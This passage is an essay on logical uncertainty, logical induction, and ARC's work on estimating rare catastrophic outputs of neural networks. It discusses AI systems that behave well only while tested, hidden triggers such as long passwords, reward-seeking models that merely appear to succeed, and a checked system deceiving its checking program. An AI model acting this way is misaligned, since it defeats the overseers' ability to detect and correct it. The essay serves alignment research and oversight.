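The philosopher David Corfield, in a comment on Yuan's post, welcomed the subject but thought that the theory left out something important. He had argued years earlier that mathematicians hold beliefs of different strengths and revise them much as Bayesians do. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure that it is right. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct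 formula was certain to pass this test, and you think there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula would be wrong and still pass. Your confidence should therefore rise to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

You already knew the area of a ring, and you learned a logical fact about your formula. Corfield thought that learning such facts also explained how old evidence can support a new theory.

Corfield was most interested in where such confidence comes from. Mathematicians often believe a conjecture because it resembles something they have proved, even when they have no general theory that covers both. Garrabrant and colleagues had admitted that nobody could direct their algorithm to look for evidence about a particular conjecture, and Corfield concluded that the algorithm would explain little about this kind of reasoning.

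Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that a logical inductor does learn one kind of analogy. Suppose a program can quickly list pairs of hard claims, one from each of two subjects, and the claims in a pair are usually both true or both false. The prices of paired claims will then come close together, except where the inductor finds a better way to predict how they differ. He added that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for making good guesses, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use it too, so the prices would have to become at least as accurate as those guesses.

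The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies come as neat lists of matching claims. Yuan thought that how people find analogies was mainly a question for cognitive science, and that the theory described how an ideal but limited mathematician should reason, which people could then compare with their own reasoning. This defence is reasonable, but the theory's guarantees hold only eventually, so it does not show which analogies a mathematician with limited time should trust.

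Garrabrant and colleagues also posted the paper in September 2016 to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online collection of research in that field of computer science. It is the only report there with the keyword "logical uncertainty". They presented a shorter version at a 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge, and were still revising the full paper in December 2020.

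"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" (2023) is the clearest case of academics building on the result. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote it with Demski, who was still at MIRI. The paper is good evidence that the result was useful to other theorists, but it is about how any limited reasoner should choose, whatever its goals.

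## Whether deep learning made the problem irrelevant

Dewey and Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would help people align systems built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A more radical argument is that these systems don't need the theory, because training teaches them to reason well under logical uncertainty. It has four premises:

1. People build advanced AI by training it, not by designing it from a theory of reasoning.
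2. Training penalises wrong predictions, so it corrects false beliefs and bad ways of forming beliefs.
3. A well-trained system therefore becomes good at reasoning under logical uncertainty, whether or not anyone understands how.
4. A list of alignment difficulties should include only what ordinary training does not supply.

If all four are true, logical uncertainty does not belong on the list, even though nobody has a full theory of it. This argument doesn't depend on logical induction.

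### Why training corrects beliefs but not goals

Yudkowsky argues for the second premise in item 21 of his 2022 list, a copy of which is on MIRI's website. He says that questions about what the world is like, and how to find out, have more or less one set of right answers, and that even a simple training process pushes a system towards them. If the system has a false belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A bad method of revising beliefs also leads to wrong predictions, and gradient descent then adjusts the method.

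Goals are different because a system can have the wrong goal and still do what its trainers want in every case they test, so nothing in those cases corrects the goal. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving many descendants. The abilities they evolved later took people to the Moon, but people no longer pursue what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky concludes that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will.

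Item 21 does not mention logical uncertainty, so applying it to the π machine is an inference. Item 24 gives that inference some support, because it makes a comparison that assumes training can teach a system arithmetic. Yudkowsky argues there that training a system to accept correction goes against the way a capable system reasons. He compares this to trying to make a system answer 555 to 222 + 222 as a special case, after it has solved so many arithmetic problems that its workings reflect arithmetic itself.

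Training could teach a system to make good guesses about the digits of π, each of which appears a tenth of the time. A common training method penalises a system by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what came next. If the system gives 7 a 30 per cent chance and divides the other 70 per cent equally among the other digits, its average penalty is about 2.42. If it gives every digit 10 per cent, the penalty falls to 2.30, so gradient descent pushes it towards 10 per cent. In a logical inductor, traders that profit from the same mistake would force the same correction.

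### Being capable and being trustworthy

The first premise is true of today's leading systems, and MIRI anticipated this. It wrote in its 2018 strategy update that people could reach AGI by trial and error without coherent concepts of what they were doing, just as evolution had produced human intelligence with no model of it. MIRI considered this a reason to develop better concepts quickly, while those who argue from deep learning conclude that we can do without them.

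There is also good evidence that trained systems become good at maths. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano notes that GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's language models, solves a high proportion of maths problems generated at random from a simple distribution. But nobody can predict that proportion by analysing how the model works, so they have to run it and count the right answers. Christiano reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and now directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment.

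The example supports the third premise as a claim about capability, but it gives less support to the claim that people can trust the system's guesses. When an AI system proves a difficult theorem and a proof checker accepts the proof, people can trust the theorem without trusting the system. Suppose the system tried 1,000 approaches, gave each a 90 per cent chance of working, and succeeded with one. The proof would be correct even though the system's probabilities were far too high.

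Most decisions can't be verified with a proof checker. An AI system that predicts where a plan will lead has to act on a probability, and people may have no way to check that probability in time. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked whether such guesses could be trusted. AI's success in mathematics weakens the idea that people need a theory before a system can make good guesses, but it doesn't show which guesses people can rely on.

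The second premise also has limits, because training can penalise an error only if the error occurs during training and a human or automated grader detects it. A system can learn from digits of π that a computer has calculated, but no penalty depends directly on its guess about the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit. That guess may still be good if the system has learned a general rule.

People who grade work they can't fully check may reward a system for seeming right. Christiano expects training to keep producing models that take unintended actions to succeed at a task, or to appear to succeed. He also thinks AI systems' strategic and conceptual work may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, even while the systems speed up other work. If so, training may produce reasoning that graders can check before it produces the reasoning that alignment researchers most need.

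Rare inputs cause a different problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a model can do well on average and still produce highly undesirable outputs on a few unusual inputs. If such an input never appears in training, no penalty corrects the model's behaviour on it. These inputs may become much more common later, for example because someone searches for them to misuse the model.

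It is also getting harder to see how models reach their conclusions. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is further evidence that training improves reasoning. But when a model writes down less of its reasoning, people can check fewer of its intermediate guesses.

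### Theory as a way to remove confusion

MIRI had a reply to the argument from deep learning in 2018, before most of this evidence existed. It wrote that solutions to its research problems were meant to provide "deconfusion" rather than direct instructions for building aligned systems. It described deconfusion as making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

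MIRI gave the example of infinity, where even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused that infinity plus eight is still infinity. Since Georg Cantor and others developed better concepts, a student can discuss such questions clearly without being a better mathematician than those of 1700. MIRI also mentioned Michael Faraday, whose understanding of electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few lines of mathematics that other people could use.

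If the goal is deconfusion, a system that reasons well does not replace a theory of reasoning. Human brains dealt with logical uncertainty long before anyone had a theory of it, but people did not understand what they were doing as a result. But the reply makes success hard to measure. Logical induction gave researchers a precise way to discuss guesses about mathematics, and perhaps that was most of the deconfusion they needed. Someone who accepts the 2018 account can therefore think the research was worthwhile and still see no reason to keep the problem on a list of dangers.

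Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four cases for this kind of research, which deep learning affects differently:

- *Incidental utility*: The research produces some useful knowledge about safety, but need not be the best use of researchers' time. For example, Wei Dai argued that studying decision theory could reveal ways in which an AI system's decision procedure might fail.
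- *Deconfusion*: People have little hope of aligning advanced AI while they remain confused about minds and agents. A better understanding would help even if it never became a precise theory.
- *Precise specification*: A theory of rationality could become exact enough for people to build at least one advanced AI system from it and understand how that system reasons.
- *Prediction*: A theory could become exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even if it is a neural network whose workings are obscure.

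Deep learning most weakens the case for precise specification. If developers train advanced AI before anyone has the theory, it may be too late to learn how to build a different kind of system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a separate objection. An engineer can build one layer of a system on top of another only if the description of the lower layer is reliable, and he expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for that. Rice and Manheim find a further objection in a summary of Christiano's views, which is that good reasoning may be messy in its details.

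Critics have made similar objections to deconfusion. Shah thought that being less confused would not do much for alignment without a precise theory. Richard Ngo pointed out that machine learning research can also make people less confused about minds. Deep learning strengthens Ngo's point because researchers can now experiment on systems that reason about mathematics, which they could not do in 2014.

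Deep learning weakens the prediction case least, because that case concerns whatever systems people actually build. It is also the most ambitious case. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made it, though some critics had assumed MIRI was trying to. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, was working towards a theory for predicting such systems. He compared it to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. In principle, quantum mechanics determines how a gas behaves, but people can't predict much about a gas by calculating what every particle does. Similarly, knowing every number in a neural network is not enough to predict its behaviour in practice.

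Agent foundations still had defenders in 2025 and 2026. They argued that engineering had not made even existing models robust, since people could still trick them into ignoring their safety training. They doubted that more engineering of the same kind would make far more capable systems safe. They thought safety would require deeper concepts, although there might be too little time to find them.

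But someone can accept this defence and still think logical uncertainty has become less important to the programme. In 2014 it seemed that an AI system might improve itself by writing the code for a smarter successor. It would then have to trust computations it had designed but could not run in advance, which is why Vingean reflection needed a theory of logical uncertainty. Today, an AI system doing the work of an AI engineer would be more likely to train its successor. It would face much the same problem as human developers, who have to find out what their training has produced.

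Human developers are logically uncertain about their models in a technical sense, but in practice their uncertainty seems much like a scientist's. They can run a model on any particular input, study what it does and form hypotheses about its behaviour on others. Where this approach works, they need better experiments rather than a theory of guesses about computations. It fails when the behaviour they worry about is too rare to appear in any experiment they can feasibly run.

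### Estimating what a network does without sampling it

ARC is trying to fill this gap with heuristic estimators, which estimate a property of a computation from partial arguments about its structure. These arguments usually start with a presumption of independence, which means treating two events as independent and multiplying their probabilities unless there is a reason to think they are connected. If someone later finds a connection, they correct the estimate.

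Mathematicians already reason like this about primes. A number N around 10<sup>100</sup> has a chance of about 1 in 230 of being prime. To estimate the chance that N and N + 2 are both prime, we can proceed as follows:

1. Presume independence. The chance is about 1/230 × 1/230, or 1 in 53,000.
2. If N is prime then it is odd, so N + 2 is odd too. This doubles the chance that N + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to about 1 in 26,500.
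3. If N is not divisible by 3, there is a 1/2 chance that N + 2 is divisible by 3, instead of the usual 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4, which makes it about 1 in 35,000.
4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about 1 in 40,000.

Each of these steps is a reason to change the estimate, and together they give a much better guess than the first step alone. None of them proves anything about a particular pair of numbers or shows that there are infinitely many such pairs.

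Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, give an example closer to AI safety. Suppose that one program checks another AI system's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of both systems shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>.

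Finding this out by running the system on random inputs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> inputs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

The answer depends heavily on whether the conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger caused all three, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A trustworthy estimate therefore needs an explanation of the network that accounts for any such trigger. ARC does not expect people to be able to read these explanations. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as a program can use it to calculate an estimate.

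The greatest benefit would be detecting systems that behave well only while they are being tested. Such a system might do something catastrophic only when it finds evidence that nobody is watching. Wu and Hilton suggest describing a probability distribution over inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to anything the system could meet after its release. Developers could then estimate the chance of a catastrophe over that distribution without thinking of the particular situation that would cause one. A catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the system could not meet the definition by accident.

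Developers could also use the estimate in training, repeatedly adjusting the system to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Training on examples can reduce a bad behaviour only after someone has found an input that causes it. But training with the estimate requires both a good estimate and a reliable way to recognise a catastrophe. Neyman and colleagues admit that a system smarter than the program checking it might find ways to deceive that program.

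### Tests on small language models

A language model reads a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Wu and Hilton tested several methods of estimating how often a model would choose a particular token as the most likely to come next when given random input. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including strings of English words and fragments of computer code.

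For each model and kind of input, they selected 256 tokens that the model produced at rates between one in 100,000 inputs and one in a billion. They found the true rates by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only as much computing time as 65,536 runs, so simple sampling would almost always have found no examples of a given token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for oversampling them. If the token appears on 1 per cent of the inputs the search produces, and each of those inputs is 10,000 times as common in the search as in the original distribution, the original probability is 0.01/10,000, or one in a million.

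Another method records the model's internal activity on a sample of inputs, just before the model chooses a token, and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then presumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. It can make about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones this way, and it counts how many of them would lead the model to choose the token.

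Both importance sampling methods did better than this one, and all three beat simple sampling. A fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. So in Wu and Hilton's only direct comparison with language models, searching for examples worked better than presuming independence.

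They remained interested in the second approach because a search sometimes can't succeed. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string calculated by a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash would take far more computation than anyone has, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But one can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of the chosen value at 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>. An AI system could also have a trigger that is very hard to find, such as a long password, and a good estimator would still have to take it into account.

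The experiment was much simpler than the problem that motivates it. The tokens in each input were independent, and the behaviour studied was the choice of a single token. The behaviour people worry about is more likely to involve a long series of actions, such as making a plan and carrying it out.

Later work found a weakness in the presumption of independence. Two quantities can be uncorrelated but still tend to be extreme at the same time, and a few extreme values dominate the internal activity of language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this distorts the method that combines two parts of each record, mainly by making rare events look more common than they are. Overestimates are safer than underestimates if the event is a catastrophe, but too many false alarms would make an estimator useless. The paper also tries reaching a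 rare event in stages. For example, if an input has a one in ten chance of passing each of six stages, given that it passed the earlier ones, it has a one in a million chance of passing all six. The stages don't need to be independent, because each probability is conditional on passing the earlier stages.

### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with randomly chosen weights. An MLP is a simple type of neural network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In most of their experiments, the unit then replaces any negative sum with zero.

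The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many inputs and average the results. Wu and colleagues instead start with the known distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer changes it. The simplest version mainly tracks the average value of each unit. The next also tracks how pairs of units vary together, and later ones add relations among three or four units. In a wide random network, any two units are nearly independent, so these relations are successively smaller corrections.

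The correction that a method leaves out can still matter in a wide network. When Wu and colleagues used a standard approximation both for how each unit varies on its own and for pairs of different units, the error did not shrink as the network got wider. They had to treat the individual units more exactly, and with that change the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n<sup>K</sup>, where n is the number of units in a layer and K is the largest number of units whose relations the method follows.

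They proved that their best method can be much faster than sampling. To reach an average squared error of about ε<sup>2</sup>, sampling takes time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>, while their method takes time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>. The theorem applies when the number of layers is fixed, the required error is small enough compared with 1/n, and each unit applies a polynomial to its total. Unlike the theorems about logical induction, it gives an error and a running time, but only up to constant factors and for wide enough networks.

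The measured results at a width of 256 units were:

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling at equal computing cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller squared error |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method follows relations among four units |

The method was also good at estimating rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each unit output only whether its total was above 3, and estimated how often this would happen. Using about as much computing time as 5,695 runs of the network, their method had a relative error of under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. Sampling that many runs would usually produce no such event. The method still beat every alternative they tested on events almost 100 times rarer.

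They also used such estimates to train a very small network to imitate another. This worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient, possibly because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights, and the weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Networks begin with random weights, so ARC plans to explain a network before training and then update the explanation with each training step. Hilton expects the updating to be much harder. Neyman and colleagues would accept an explanation that took as much computing time to find as the network took to train, since doubling the total computing time would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

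Even the starting case, random networks, is unfinished. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods of estimating what these networks do. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers of 256 units, roughly where ARC's own method starts to fail. Contestants may use language models to write their entries, so in this narrow case, the reasoning that AI systems gained from training could help people estimate what such systems do. People can judge the entries by comparing them with very large samples, though ARC warned that contestants, or their language models, could easily cheat the program that counts how much computation the entries use.

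### How close this is to logical uncertainty

Uncertainty about the probability of a rare output fits the definition of logical uncertainty. If the developers know the network's weights and have specified the distribution of its inputs, the probability of a catastrophe is a fixed number. In principle, they could find it by running the network on every possible input. As with the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, they don't need any new observations, but they don't have enough computing power to do the calculation.

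The two research programmes also share a starting point. Wu and colleagues trace their work to a 2022 paper in which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general way to make estimates that are deductive but not certain. ARC has also written about the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians sometimes think an unproved statement is probably true. Yuan had hoped logical induction would help explain this.

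But ARC wants estimates of particular quantities within a fixed amount of time, rather than eventual guarantees about every sentence. Neyman and colleagues conjecture a "matching sampling principle", under which every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, that allows a program to do at least as well as sampling. For example, if the program has as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, its average squared error should be no larger than that of averaging the network's outputs on 10,000 random inputs. Researchers can use this standard to tell when an estimator has failed, which they can't do on any particular day with the logical induction criterion.

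The two approaches also treat patterns differently. Suppose a program takes one of about a million possible inputs, a simple argument suggests its average output is 0, and the first 100 inputs tried all give 1. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. According to Neyman and colleagues, a heuristic estimator should count the 100 known outputs and leave the others at 0, which gives an average of about 0.0001. If the program always outputs 1, its structure should contain a reason, and the estimator should change its answer only when given that reason.

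ARC wants the estimator to rely on reasons instead of examples, because a network that behaves well only when tested will produce many reassuring examples, and a reasoner that generalises from them may be badly wrong. A logical inductor would do nearly the opposite, because it can learn how often 7s appear in π without any explanation of why they are that common. For most purposes this is an advantage. The inductor could also learn from theorems about the network's structure, but nothing guarantees that it would do so in time.

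ARC's problem is the strongest counterexample to the argument from deep learning. Training can make an AI system excellent at guessing the results of computations and still leave people uncertain about the computation the system itself carries out. They could ask the system, but they would have to trust its answer to a question on which they already doubted it. The third premise is about an AI's reasoning under logical uncertainty, whereas ARC's problem is about the logical uncertainty of the people responsible for the AI. Training on samples does not reliably remove that uncertainty, so by the fourth premise it belongs on the list of alignment problems.

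ARC's work is one way to reduce the ignorance about AI models that Yudkowsky described in item 25, so the counterexample does not show that he left something out in 2022. It also does not show that the 2014 agenda had identified this danger, because Soares and Fallenstein did not propose using a theory of ideal reasoning to estimate the chance of rare catastrophic behaviour in a trained network.

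ARC may not succeed. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. When simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, for example, people have in practice always been able to work out why. The second is that finding such explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks, and he gives this less than an even chance. He estimates a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work themselves.

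*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the objection that an explanation of why a network performs well in training may leave out a secret plan to misbehave later, because the plan doesn't affect that performance. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied there in 2026 that most such questions now had much clearer answers, though perhaps not more comforting ones. A reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* thought that ARC had based its whole plan on heuristic arguments without results to justify it. The work on random networks answers part of this objection, but it doesn't show that the method will work once a network has gained structure from training.

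Some researchers with similar aims have turned to more immediate work. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly been trying to understand neural networks' mechanisms completely, would now concentrate on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This includes looking inside models for signs of misaligned reasoning that they don't write down. Such monitoring could catch dangerous reasoning when it occurs, but developers could not use it alone to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave in situations that neither they nor the model have encountered.
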